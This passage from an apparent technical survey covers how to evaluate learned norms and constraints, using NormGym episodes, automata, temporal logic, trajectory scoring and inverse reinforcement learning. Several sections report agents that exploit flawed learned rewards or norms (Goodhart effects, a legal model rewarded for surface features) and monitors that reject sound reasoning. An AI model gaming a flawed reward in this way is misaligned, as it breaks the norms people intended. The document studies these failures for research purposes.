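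The human score of 88.0% uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but not how well people usually do.

Changing the layout seems to reduce success only slightly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 83 of 150 episodes in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere. The effect was larger for access norms, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 69.4% to 44.4% in unseen layouts. When the model knew the norm, its success stayed at 100%, so complying was no harder in the new layouts and its beliefs about the norms must have transferred poorly. Some of those beliefs may have described places in the café instead of a rule that applies anywhere. The model's overall drop was small because its scores on procedure and coordination norms rose.

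### Scoring the belief directly

Joint success measures behaviour, and it is much more sensitive to missed prohibitions than to false ones. The test episodes force the newcomer into situations where the true norm applies, but a false prohibition lowers joint success only if it keeps the newcomer from its goals. Claude Opus 5 had many false prohibitions. When Li and colleagues split its final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid.

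Li and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to score the stated beliefs from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with 70% of a sample of its scores. The scale measures how close a belief's wording is to the true norm rather than how many actions the belief gets wrong, so a belief with the correct rule and an additional incorrect constraint can still score 6, however wide that constraint is.

The permissibility function would allow a direct classification score. After the 200 steps, a tester could:

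1. freeze the newcomer's belief and draw states from new episodes;
2. choose a state, fix what the other agents do next, and list the moves open to the newcomer;
3. ask, for each move, whether the belief forbids it;
4. run the simulator one step for each move to get s′, and compute w;
5. count the correct, false and missed prohibitions.

Each state gives up to five queries, and at most one is about the move the newcomer would actually make. The state has to include enough history to determine the answer, because one norm permits sitting down only after a visit to a marked zone, and another depends on whether the agent moved on the previous turn.

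Li and colleagues already use a test of this kind to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The model reads the history of an episode and judges whether another agent's proposed move breaks the norm. On 1,600 examples from norms outside its training, half of them violations, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. Accuracy alone does not determine precision. Here, 79.9% could mean a recall of about 60% with a false positive rate of zero, or a recall of 100% with a false positive rate of 40%. If only 5% of moves were violations, precision would be 100% in the first case and 12% in the second.

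The model trained only on these judgements still had a joint success of 0.0% on new norms. Training on both judgements and actions raised it to 13.7%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had remarked that producing compliant behaviour is generally harder to learn than recognising it. The full test is also harder because the model has to gather its own evidence while pursuing a task.

### A harmless habit and a false prohibition

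Li and colleagues tested directly whether a model would mistake a habit for the norm. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned. The agents all left by the same door for procedure norms, and paused after every move for access and allocation norms.

According to the main text, the model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never identified the habit as the norm. The appendix adds that both failures were on norms that forbid a door. When the forbidden door was the bottom one, the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the ban. This is consistent with the main text, because the model never gave "pause after every move" as the rule, but the habit still led it to a false norm. The appendix notes a different kind of failure in the other case but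 does not describe it.

Chance may account for part of the drop. Each of the eight norms had a perfect record over six episodes, and a model with a 90% chance of success in each episode would succeed in all six 53% of the time. Running the same norms again without the habit would show how many failures to expect anyway.

A false belief can also persist despite much contrary evidence. From step 40 to step 96 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves in that time, and none was sanctioned. Every violation in NormGym is sanctioned, so a single unsanctioned move was enough to refute the belief. The model dropped it only when its own move was sanctioned at step 96. Querying the model about a few of those moves would have revealed the false prohibition immediately.

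The language models' beliefs typically improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing compliant behaviour. The test format may be partly responsible. The prompt lists the other agents' positions over the last ten steps, but it records past sanctions only for the newcomer. A sanction on anyone else appears as a red cross in the current image, and later prompts omit it unless the model mentioned it in its own notes.

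### Designing counterfactual queries

Like boundary pairs, a good set of counterfactual queries changes one feature at a time, but it also includes changes to features that should make no difference. Suppose a newcomer has seen only agents in orange shirts leave, always by the left door. Two of NormGym's norms fit: "everyone leaves by the left door", and "orange leaves by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right". Changing only the shirt color to green separates them, because the left door stays permitted under the first norm and becomes forbidden under the second.

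*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) scores language models on counterfactual queries, using cases labelled by a solver. Among other things, it measures whether a model can distinguish changes that should alter the verdict from those that should not. A tester of learned norms could report results for the two kinds of change separately, because a norm that forbids everything fails every pair of cases in which the verdict should change but never changes its verdict when it shouldn't.

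A further test holds the norm fixed while the environment changes. How much this reveals about the learned norm depends on what changes. Peng and Billard taught a robot to avoid four cups, then shifted the start and the goal, and the robot still avoided them. Because the cups stayed where they were, a constraint that encoded only their positions would also pass. Moving the cups would show whether the robot had learned anything about cups. Cho and colleagues changed the geometry by testing one of their learned constraints at tilt angles of 45 and 90 degrees in both directions. The tester also has to work out the true labels again from the rule for each new layout. For example, NormGym defines its seating areas by the positions of the doors, so the same norm forbids different seats in different buildings.

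Norms learned as rewards are especially likely to fail in new environments, because a penalty that deters an action in one place may be too small in another, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the two paths. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this in four grid worlds, where they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the rate of random moves to 10%. Agents with learned penalties entered forbidden squares, while agents with learned hard constraints eventually avoided them. The hard constraints needed more data, and their guarantee covers only violations that would have earned more reward in both environments. A cutoff on the penalty would miss the penalties' failure, because the penalty is the same in both environments, so the tester has to compare whole paths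 in the new one.

Transfer may also fail because the demonstrations are too alike. Earlier work proved that rewards can transfer if the expert has acted under sufficiently different dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method that chooses which dynamics to demonstrate next. The method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

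Finally, the test needs permitted actions that are unusual, such as leaving the kitchen by the right-hand door. In a simulator, the tester can create them by giving every demonstrator a harmless habit and then asking about actions that break the habit but obey the norm. The share of these actions that the learned norm forbids measures how far the habit has been learned as part of the norm. This share should be reported separately, because a few such queries would barely change a score averaged over hundreds of ordinary ones. About 60 are enough to be useful, because a norm that wrongly forbids 5% of unusual actions has less than a 5% chance of classifying 60 random ones without an error.

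## Scoring whole trajectories

Kitchen staff in the care home must wash their hands before serving food. They may have washed them many steps earlier, so if the state records only where people are and what they are holding, no verdict based on a single state-action pair can be right every time. Norms about counts, such as one dose of a medicine per round, and about deadlines, such as returning the trolley before the kitchen closes, have the same problem. The tester can add the relevant history to the state, as with the running total for a budgeted cost, or use whole trajectories as queries.

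*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) defines a general form for many of these norms. A conditional norm has a condition that triggers it, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline. A trajectory violates a prohibition if the condition holds at some step, the prohibited state occurs at that step or later, and no deadline state comes in between. "After emptying the bin, do not serve until you have washed" fits this form, with washing as the deadline. A trajectory violates an obligation if the deadline arrives and the required state has not occurred since the condition held.

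Conditional norms can't express every limit on how many times an action occurs. Suppose one nurse gives a dose, records it and leaves, while another gives two doses in a row, records them and leaves. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that no set of conditional norms can permit the first pattern and forbid the second. A norm's condition and its prohibited state may occur at the same step, so a ban on giving a dose after one has been given would also forbid the first dose. A learner limited to these norms must misclassify one of the two trajectories, unless the state records how many doses the resident has had. Even when a suitable norm exists, finding one that classifies every labelled trajectory correctly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

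### An automaton with three states

An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence of actions. The hand-washing norm needs three states: unclean, clean and violated. The automaton starts each shift in unclean. Washing moves it to clean, and emptying the bin moves it back to unclean. Serving moves it from unclean to violated, but has no effect in clean. No action leads out of violated. The automaton rejects a trajectory that ends in violated and accepts any other.

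| Step | First trajectory | State afterwards | Second trajectory | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wash | Clean | Wash | Clean |
| 2 | Serve | Clean | Serve | Clean |
| 3 | Empty bin | Unclean | Empty bin | Unclean |
| 4 | Wash | Clean | Serve | Violated |
| 5 | Serve | Clean | Wash | Violated |

The automaton accepts the first trajectory and rejects the second, although both contain the same five actions. A norm that classified each action without its history would have to classify both trajectories the same way. If the tester adds the automaton's state to the description of the situation, the tester can again judge each situation-action pair on its own, because serving is forbidden in the state "unclean" and permitted in the state "clean". Cho and colleagues use the same method to train agents under norms about the order of actions.

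Temporal logic expresses such norms as formulas. One attempt at the hand-washing norm is

(¬serve U wash) ∧ G(bin → (¬serve U wash)),

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∧ "and", → "if … then", and G "at every step". The formula gives the right verdict on both trajectories in the table. But U requires the washing to happen eventually, so the formula also rejects a shift in which someone only empties the bin, which the automaton accepts. This matters for recordings that stop early. A formula with U can reject a trajectory because the recording ended before the person washed, whereas a conditional obligation counts as violated only once its deadline arrives.

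*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a search that finds such differences automatically. The search follows two formulas through every possible sequence of events, shortest first, and stops when one formula accepts a sequence that the other rejects. If it ends without finding a difference, the formulas are equivalent. The learner shows the sequence to a teacher, who says only whether it is acceptable, and each answer eliminates at least one candidate formula.

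They tested the learner with a simulated teacher on 36 target formulas. It identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial trajectories, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more in four simulated environments that ruled some sequences out. The search covered formulas up to one symbol longer than the target, a limit that a real user wouldn't know how to set.

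A trajectory that separates two norms doesn't show how often they differ in practice. To estimate that, the tester needs random trajectories from the setting of interest. If the learned and true norms agree on all P sampled trajectories, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most ln(20)/P of trajectories from the same source, which is about 1% when P is 300.

### Combining step verdicts

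A learned norm that judges single pairs can also judge a trajectory. The usual rule is to reject the trajectory if the norm forbids any of its steps. Suppose the norm wrongly forbids a share q of permitted steps and catches a share r of forbidden ones. If errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a permitted trajectory of T steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ,

and the chance that it catches at least one of k forbidden steps is

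1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With q = 1%, the norm rejects 63% of permitted 100-step trajectories. With r = 80%, it catches 96% of trajectories that contain two forbidden steps. The care-home robot's false positive rate of 2.1% under uniform sampling would make it reject 88% of permitted 100-step trajectories. Even its 0.3% rate on held-out demonstrations would make it reject 26%.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives an example of this accumulation with AI monitors that look for errors in other models' reasoning. In one condition, the monitor judged each step without seeing later ones, and a single objection was enough to reject the whole chain of reasoning. The monitors accepted between 17.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 96.7% (Claude Fable 5) of sound reasoning. Their balanced accuracy averaged 0.614, compared with 0.637 when they saw everything at once. The two conditions differed in more than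 the number of verdicts, so accumulation may explain only part of the gap.

### Why errors cluster

Errors in a learned norm are rarely independent. A deterministic norm always classifies the same pair the same way, so if an agent waits for 20 steps in a wrongly forbidden spot, one mistake produces 20 errors. Suppose 5% of permitted 100-step trajectories include such a 20-step wait, and the norm makes no other errors. It then wrongly forbids 1% of steps, as in the calculation above, but rejects only 5% of the trajectories.

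Errors could also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. A norm that wrongly rejects 1% of permitted steps could reject anywhere from 1% of permitted 100-step trajectories, if every step in those is wrongly rejected, to all of them, if each contains exactly one error. Likewise, a norm that catches 80% of forbidden steps might catch only 80% of trajectories with two such steps. Someone who serves with unwashed hands twice is probably breaking the same rule in the same way, so the norm may catch both steps or miss both. Testers can't work out the trajectory rates from the step rates alone, so they should measure those directly.

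Norms about order have another source of clustered errors, because misinterpreting one action can affect every later verdict. For example, if the learned automaton does not treat hand gel as washing, it stays in the unclean state after someone uses gel and rejects the next serving, however many permitted steps come in between.

The tester can allow for clustering when setting a threshold. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways to limit false alarms across an image generator's steps. The first divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the steps, which can be far too cautious when nearby scores are correlated. The second sets a single cutoff using the highest score from each calibration run. For a 5% limit over 18 steps, the first method needs at least 359 calibration runs and the second at least 19. A tester of learned norms could apply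 the second method to held-out demonstrations, using the score of the most suspicious step in each.

Length can also distort a comparison between permitted and forbidden trajectories. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a test of monitors for robots in which all 262 failures were episodes that ran out of time at 220 steps. A score that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an area under the ROC curve of 0.979, which fell to 0.637 after a correction for length. A learned norm could get a similarly inflated score if the forbidden trajectories in its test were longer than the permitted ones, since even random objections would then occur in them more often.

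### Credit for partly correct verdicts

An automaton can give a verdict after every step, and the tester has to decide how much credit a partly correct sequence of verdicts deserves. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, define three measures for Moore machines, which are automata that output a symbol in each state:

- Strong accuracy is 1 if the whole output sequence is right and 0 otherwise.
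- Medium accuracy is the share of the sequence that comes before the first error.
- Weak accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right.

In their example, the correct output is 0012 and the learned machine outputs 0022. Strong accuracy is 0, medium accuracy is 2/4 and weak accuracy is 3/4.

A norm can output "no violation yet" or "violated" after each step. Suppose the true violation in a 100-step trajectory happens at step 90. The table shows scores for four learned norms that first output "violated" at different steps.

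| Learned norm first objects at | Verdict on whole trajectory | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 90 | Right | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Step 95 | Right | 0 | 89% | 95% |
| Step 10 | Right | 0 | 9% | 20% |
| Never | Wrong | 0 | 89% | 89% |

Strong accuracy gives a five-step delay the same score as a complete miss. Medium accuracy does too, because it excludes everything after step 89. Weak accuracy gives them different scores, but a norm that never objects still gets 89%, for the same reason that ordinary accuracy scores an empty norm too highly. Medium accuracy suits a robot that halts at the first objection, since a false alarm at step 10 ends the task and makes later verdicts irrelevant. For any of these measures, the tester should report scores for permitted and forbidden trajectories separately.

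Giantamidis and Tripakis tried three learning algorithms on random machines with 25 possible outputs, using training data that contained enough information to determine the whole machine. The best algorithm, which merges states whenever the data allow it, scored 100% on every measure. The simplest one stores the training sequences as a tree and ignores any input it has not seen at that point. On machines with 50 states, its strong accuracy was 0%, its medium accuracy 32.4% and its weak accuracy 35.4%. The small gap between the last two figures shows that after its first error, the learned machine was right about only about 4% of the remaining outputs, which is what guessing among 25 symbols would achieve.

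To contain enough information in this sense, the data must visit every state and include continuations that distinguish states with the same output. The unclean and clean states both output "no violation yet", and only a later serving of food distinguishes them. A learned norm that omits the washing requirement would get a perfect score on a test set in which nobody serves food.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

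The norm that flags step 10 in the table classifies the whole trajectory correctly, but the step it flagged may have been a harmless walk through an empty lounge. Such false alarms inflate recall over trajectories. Suppose a norm flags 80% of forbidden steps and 1% of permitted ones, again with independent errors. In 100-step trajectories with one forbidden step, it flags that step in 80% of trajectories and flags only permitted steps in another 13%, so recall over trajectories is 93%. If the forbidden step comes last, it is the first step flagged in only 30% of trajectories.

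The monitors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* had this problem too. When judging step by step, they rejected 57.8% of the flawed reasoning but scored only 0.196 for locating the error exactly.

One check is to compare the first step the learned norm flags with the step where the true violation occurs. This works less well when the violation is an omission, because no single step is the violation. The tester can instead repair the trajectory, for example by inserting the missing wash, and score it again. If the norm still rejects the repaired version, it rejected the original at least partly because of something other than the true violation.

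People who label trajectories can also say what kind of violation they see. Roy and Huang's learner can query them about whether something happened that should not have, whether something required was missing, or whether events came in the wrong order, as well as about unfinished tasks and repetition. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The hint that a pickup should lead to a delivery reduced the number of labelled trajectories from 20 to 16. The hint doesn't fully specify the norm, because picking up two objects and then delivering would satisfy it. A tester could use the same questions to sort a learned norm's errors.

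### The STAMINA competition

Public contests have long scored learned automata by how they classify sequences. Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues describe one such contest, STAMINA, in *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*. It opened in 2010 for programs that infer models of software from examples of its behaviour. The organisers generated 100 target automata of about 50 states each. Competitors received sequences labelled as accepted or rejected, inferred an automaton, and used it to classify an unlabelled test set. They submitted only the resulting labels, as a string of ones and zeros, so they could use any form of model.

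The problems varied in alphabet size (2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 symbols) and training set size (100%, 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the full set). Each of the 20 combinations had five automata, and a competitor had to pass on all five to solve that combination.

Earlier contests had drawn test sequences at random from a two-symbol alphabet. With many symbols, nearly every random sequence is one that the target rejects, so a program could reach 99% accuracy by rejecting almost everything. The STAMINA organisers therefore made sequences from the target itself:

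1. To make an accepted sequence, they walked through the automaton from its starting state, choosing among the available transitions at random.
2. To make a rejected one, they inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in an accepted sequence, with three edits on average, and discarded the result if the target still accepted it.
3. They generated 20,000 sequences with the two kinds in balance, split them equally between training and testing, and removed from the test pool any that were duplicates.
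4. They drew up to 1,500 of the remaining test sequences at random.

Rejected sequences made this way resemble real behaviour, but most are easier to classify than the single-edit pairs in MLRegTest. If the number of edits follows the Poisson distribution the organisers used, probably no more than one in six rejected sequences came from a single edit.

The score, called the balanced classification rate, was balanced accuracy computed with a harmonic mean, as in F1, instead of an ordinary mean. A program that accepts everything scores zero, compared with 50% under the ordinary mean. Unlike F1, the score doesn't depend on which class is positive. The care-home robot's norm would score 88.0% on single pairs, slightly below its ordinary balanced accuracy of 88.9%.

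The pass mark was 0.99, which allows about 14 errors on 1,500 test sequences, half of each kind. Competitors who fell short did not see their score, so they could not work out the answers through repeated submissions. The best algorithm known before the competition averaged 0.99 with two symbols and the full training data, though it did not pass on all five automata. For 50 symbols, it averaged 0.81 with the full training data and 0.50 with an eighth of it.

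Walkinshaw and colleagues also planned to trace each misclassified sequence through the target automaton to find which states and transitions a program had got wrong. This helps with verdicts that are right for the wrong reason, because it connects errors on many sequences to a common cause.

*STAMINA* (Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues, 2012) reports that the contest attracted numerous entries, many of them substantially better than the earlier state of the art. The winner, DFASAT, merged states using a heuristic and then passed the smaller problem to a general-purpose logic solver. The data sets are still used, for instance in a student thesis by Chirov (2025) on a similar combination of methods.

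### Learning norms about order from demonstrations

STAMINA supplied both permitted and forbidden examples, but a robot that learns from demonstrations sees only permitted trajectories. ILCL, the method of Cho and colleagues, generates trajectories during training to serve as forbidden examples. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas to find one that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many as possible of the trajectories from agents trained so far. A new agent then learns to maximize reward under that formula, and its trajectories are added to the set for the next round. The search treats all the agents' trajectories as forbidden, although some may be permitted, and a penalty on long formulas makes the search less likely to add rules just to exclude those.

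They tested ILCL on four simulated tasks:

- In the first navigation task, the agent must always avoid red regions, and must avoid blue ones until it has reached green.
- In the second, it must visit red, green and blue regions in that order.
- In the wiping task, a roller must press on the surface between two points and stay off it elsewhere.
- In the peg task, a gripper must keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole once the peg has tilted past a certain angle, and in contact with the gripper's jaw until it is fully inserted.

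The methods learned from 20 demonstrations in the navigation tasks and 100 in each of the others. An episode counted as a violation if the agent broke the true formula at any step. In the environments used for learning, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its highest rate in the first navigation task was 32.5%, which Cho and colleagues report as 50.4% lower than the best competing method's.

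These rates combine errors in the formula with the agent's failures to obey it. To separate the two, Cho and colleagues took 1,000 trajectories that obeyed a learned formula and checked them against the true one. In the first navigation task, 1.3% broke the true formula, and in the peg task, 11.2% did. Including the results given earlier for wiping and the second navigation task, the average was 7.8%. These percentages are the share of permitted verdicts that are wrong, so they count trajectories the learned formula should have forbidden but not those it forbade wrongly.

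The learned formula for the first navigation task contains both errors. It requires a distance of more than 0.205 from red regions, while the true norm requires only 0.2, so it wrongly rejects a trajectory that passes red at 0.202. It also counts green as reached at any distance below 0.081 instead of 0.08, so an agent whose closest distance to green is 0.0805 can satisfy the learned formula but break the true norm.

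Three of the five competing methods evaluated one state-action pair at a time, and they had much higher violation rates. The first navigation task shows why, because entering a blue region is forbidden before the agent reaches green and permitted afterwards. A method that uses only the current position must be wrong in one of those cases. The comparison doesn't show that a logical formula is necessary, because Cho and colleagues did not give the single-pair methods a record of which regions the agent had visited. A fairer test of the formula would add that record to the state for every method.

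In unseen environments, ILCL again had the lowest violation rates. The competing methods broke the norm in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for a reward-learning method that did better on wiping, largely because its agent often got stuck at the starting point. ILCL's rate in the peg task rose to 63.3%, although most of the violations were slight. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the all-or-nothing count and partly to a training procedure that sometimes favors reward over compliance. Episode length may also have contributed, since they doubled the limit from 30 steps to 60 for this test. If violations were independent and equally likely at every step, a rate of 63.3% over 60 steps would correspond to 39% over 30.

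## Classification scores and the behaviour of an agent that follows the norm

Cho and colleagues measured violation rates by watching agents, not by querying the learned formula. Peng and Billard describe this as the typical test for constraints stored as neural networks. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to earn the nominal reward within the learned constraint. They then measured the reward it earned when each episode ended at the first violation of the true norm, and the number of violations per step when violations did not end the episode.

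In one task, Anwar and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from the origin. The robot moves backwards more easily than forwards, and the true norm forbids any position more than 3 units behind the origin, so an agent trained without the norm tends to break it. Agents trained under the constraint that their method had learned did as well as the expert, and so did agents trained under a baseline constraint adapted from an imitation method.

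### Good behaviour under a bad norm

Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraints to two new agents, a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle and the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The new agents reached the expert's level under Anwar and colleagues' own constraint. Under the baseline constraint, they never broke the true norm but earned less than an agent trained with no norm, even though that agent's episodes ended as soon as it broke the norm. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the baseline forbade too many state-action pairs. This hadn't shown up in the first test, presumably because the original robot could do its task without those pairs.

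*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found the same problem in 2022 on grids small enough to inspect. The researchers drew four maps of forbidden squares on a 7-by-7 grid and compared them with the maps that four methods recovered from an expert's journeys. Three of the methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the recovered maps were very different from the true ones, and most of them forbade too much. Some methods included a term meant to keep the forbidden set small, but it had little effect.

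Suppose, for example, that the best permitted route across such a grid covers 13 squares, and the true norm forbids 6 of the other 36. A learned norm that forbids all 36 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 17%. An agent trained under it still takes the expert's route every time, earns the expert's reward and breaks no rule. A missed prohibition can also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. For example, a robot delivering trays has no reason to enter the treatment room, even if the learned norm omits the ban on it.

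A low violation rate is even weaker evidence when the agent is failing at its task. The benchmark also included a driving task based on recordings of German motorway traffic, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second. One method's agent broke the limit in 14% of runs, compared with 24% to 33% for the other three. But its average reward before any violation was −19.3, against −0.9 to 1.0 for the others, and it left the road far more often. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar case in 2026. In one of their mazes, an imitation method that learns no constraint broke the true norm on 0.1% of steps, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

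### Different behaviour under equally good norms

An agent's poor behaviour doesn't prove that the norm it learned from is poor. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a plain classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Agents trained under the classifier did much worse, so they concluded that their method learned better constraints. Peng and Billard re-ran the original code on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, and also measured intersection over union (IoU). The two learned constraints had the same IoU, but the agent trained under the classifier earned less reward.

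Peng and Billard traced the difference to the way training penalises cost. The agent maximises its reward minus a multiplier, λ, times the amount by which its cost exceeds a budget. Training raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. The problem then develops as follows:

1. In a state that the expert and the agent visit equally often, Anwar and colleagues' method learns a cost of 0. The classifier outputs 0.5, so the state gets a cost of 0.5.
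2. The budget is zero according to Peng and Billard, and very small according to the original paper. The classifier's agent is therefore over budget however well it behaves.
3. λ keeps rising for the classifier, while for the other method it levels off.
4. A very large λ makes the reward almost irrelevant. If the classifier's costs for permitted states vary between 0.48 and 0.52, this meaningless difference is worth 4 points per step when λ is 100.

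Peng and Billard then changed the classifier so that a state incurred a cost only if its output fell below 0.2. λ levelled off, and the reward eventually matched the reward under Anwar and colleagues' method. These results are better evidence than the matching IoU, because norms with the same IoU can make different errors. A norm that includes 40 of 50 true prohibitions and no false ones has an IoU of 80%, and so does one that includes 48 true prohibitions and 10 false ones.

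The paper's notation is inconsistent in ways that could mislead anyone repeating the experiment. The network's output, ζ, normally means the probability that a state is permitted. In the passage on HalfCheetah, ζ = 0 means that a state has no cost, but a few lines later a state incurs a cost only if ζ is below 0.2, which is the opposite convention. In the main text, an indicator equals 1 for permitted states, but the reward formula subtracts a penalty whenever it equals 1, so code that followed both equations literally would punish the agent for obeying the norm.

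### Comparing with an agent that knows the true norm

Training an agent on the true norm shows how many violations to expect even when the norm is perfect. Zhang and colleagues did this in their mazes by planning a route through the squares that a norm permitted, then using a simple controller to steer the agent along it. The agent sometimes clipped the corners of obstacles even with the true norm.

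| Maze | IoU of Zhang and colleagues' learned constraint | Steps in violation, learned constraint | Steps in violation, true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.590 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Zigzag | 0.698 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Wide | 0.724 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.815 | 8.0% | 0.0% |

In Zigzag, most of the violations would probably have happened anyway. In Disk, the controller made no errors, so the learned constraint is the likely cause of all the violations there. Disk also has the highest IoU of the four mazes, and the gap between the last two columns grows steadily as IoU rises. Four mazes are too few to establish a pattern, and the results varied widely between runs. Still, a higher IoU in one maze than in another clearly doesn't mean safer behaviour there. One possible reason is that the best route round a disc stays close to its edge, where it would matter if the learned constraint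 missed even a thin strip of the forbidden area.

Within each maze, IoU was a better guide to violations. Zhang and colleagues' method had a higher IoU and fewer violations than both competing methods in all four mazes. Its violation rate averaged 7.5% over the mazes, compared with 18.1% and 20.3% for the other two.

Running an agent that knows the true norm can also show that a test is unsuitable. For the 2022 benchmark, researchers tried requiring a gap of 60 metres between cars. Even an agent trained on that rule drove badly, because it learned to leave the road to keep its distance, so they used 20 metres instead. The NormGym episodes in which GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm in advance are the same kind of control.

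### From a good score to good behaviour

The opposite inference, from a good classification score to good behaviour, needs three premises:

1. The learned norm rarely permits a forbidden query drawn from the query distribution Q.
2. The agent visits state-action pairs about as often as Q draws them.
3. The agent does only what the learned norm permits.

If all three hold, the agent will rarely break the true norm.

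Engineers can nearly guarantee that an agent obeys a norm. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) describe a system that masks every action it judges infeasible, setting its probability to zero and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. They supply the rules, and the system learns to recognise the facts that the rules depend on, such as which digits are already in a sudoku grid. On 5-by-5 grids with handwritten digits, 2.5% of episodes contained a violation at the end of training, compared with 100% for a standard learner without the mask. Since the agent can't choose an action that the mask rules out, the remaining violations must come from errors in the mask.

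An agent that follows a learned norm can still break the true norm often, because training for reward changes which state-action pairs it visits. Suppose a care home forbids three shortcuts, which would save a robot 5, 4 and 3 minutes. A learned norm that forbids only the first two has a recall of 67%. A robot that obeys it takes the third shortcut on every round, so it breaks the true norm as often as a robot with no norm, which would take the first shortcut every time.

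Raising recall may therefore make little difference until the learned norm catches every forbidden action that would benefit the agent. If ten forbidden shortcuts would each save time on the same round, and the norm catches each with an independent probability of 80%, the chance that it catches all ten is only 11%, rising to 60% if it catches each with a probability of 95%. This is also why the care-home norm's recall fell to 20% on the visits of the shortcut-seeking agent.

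### How stronger training shifts the queries

Many training methods penalise the agent for straying from its starting policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, with this penalty, judging a reward model by the policy it produces amounts to reweighting its errors exponentially. For a single choice, an action with reward r gets a weight proportional to e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

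Suppose Q matches the starting policy, and of the actions it draws that the learned norm permits, 1% are truly forbidden. Each forbidden action earns 5 more than a permitted one.

| β | Weight of a missed prohibition relative to a permitted action | Share of the trained agent's actions that break the true norm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 11% |
| 1 | 148 | 60% |
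| 0.5 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The learned norm and its score under Q are the same in every row. If the forbidden actions earned 5 less than the permitted ones, training would bring the violation rate below 1%.

Whether violating a norm increases reward depends on the norm and the task. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a simulated legged robot with limits on its speed, tilt and hip movement. Speed violations correlated positively with reward under all seven training methods for which the paper reports correlations, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.81. The coefficients for tilt violations ranged from −0.27 to 0.22. This suggests that a learned norm that misses the speed limit would be more dangerous than one that misses the tilt limit. However, speed violations occurred in no more than 3.3% of steps, perhaps because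 such speeds are hard to reach.

Optimising a flawed reward harder only sometimes lowers the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained agents in small simulated environments on a mixture of the true reward and a random one. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the mixture harder. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as length. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero.

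### Low error without low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a learned reward can have a low average error and still produce a bad policy. They measure error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards under the distribution that supplied the data, as a share of the true reward's range. They express regret, the true reward lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The theorem has two conditions:

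- Some policy has a regret of at least L.
- The state-action pairs which that policy visits have a total probability below ε under the data distribution.

There is then a reward function with an error below ε for which this bad policy is optimal. One such function equals the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it gives the maximum reward. Those pairs have a total probability below ε, so the average error is also below ε. The bad policy earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can do better. In the care home, a bad route that uses 5 of the 1,000 pairs covers 0.5% of the probability under uniform sampling, so a reward function with an average error of 0.5% or less can make that route optimal.

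The theorem shows that such a reward function exists, but doesn't show that a learning method is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues also proved that if the data distribution gives every pair some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. However, the error may have to be very small. With 1,000 equally likely pairs, an average error of ε points could come from a single pair whose reward is wrong by 1,000ε. Over 100 steps, the learned reward could then overrate a bad policy by up to 100,000ε and underrate a good one by as much. This simple argument guarantees a loss below 1 point only if ε is below 0.000005.

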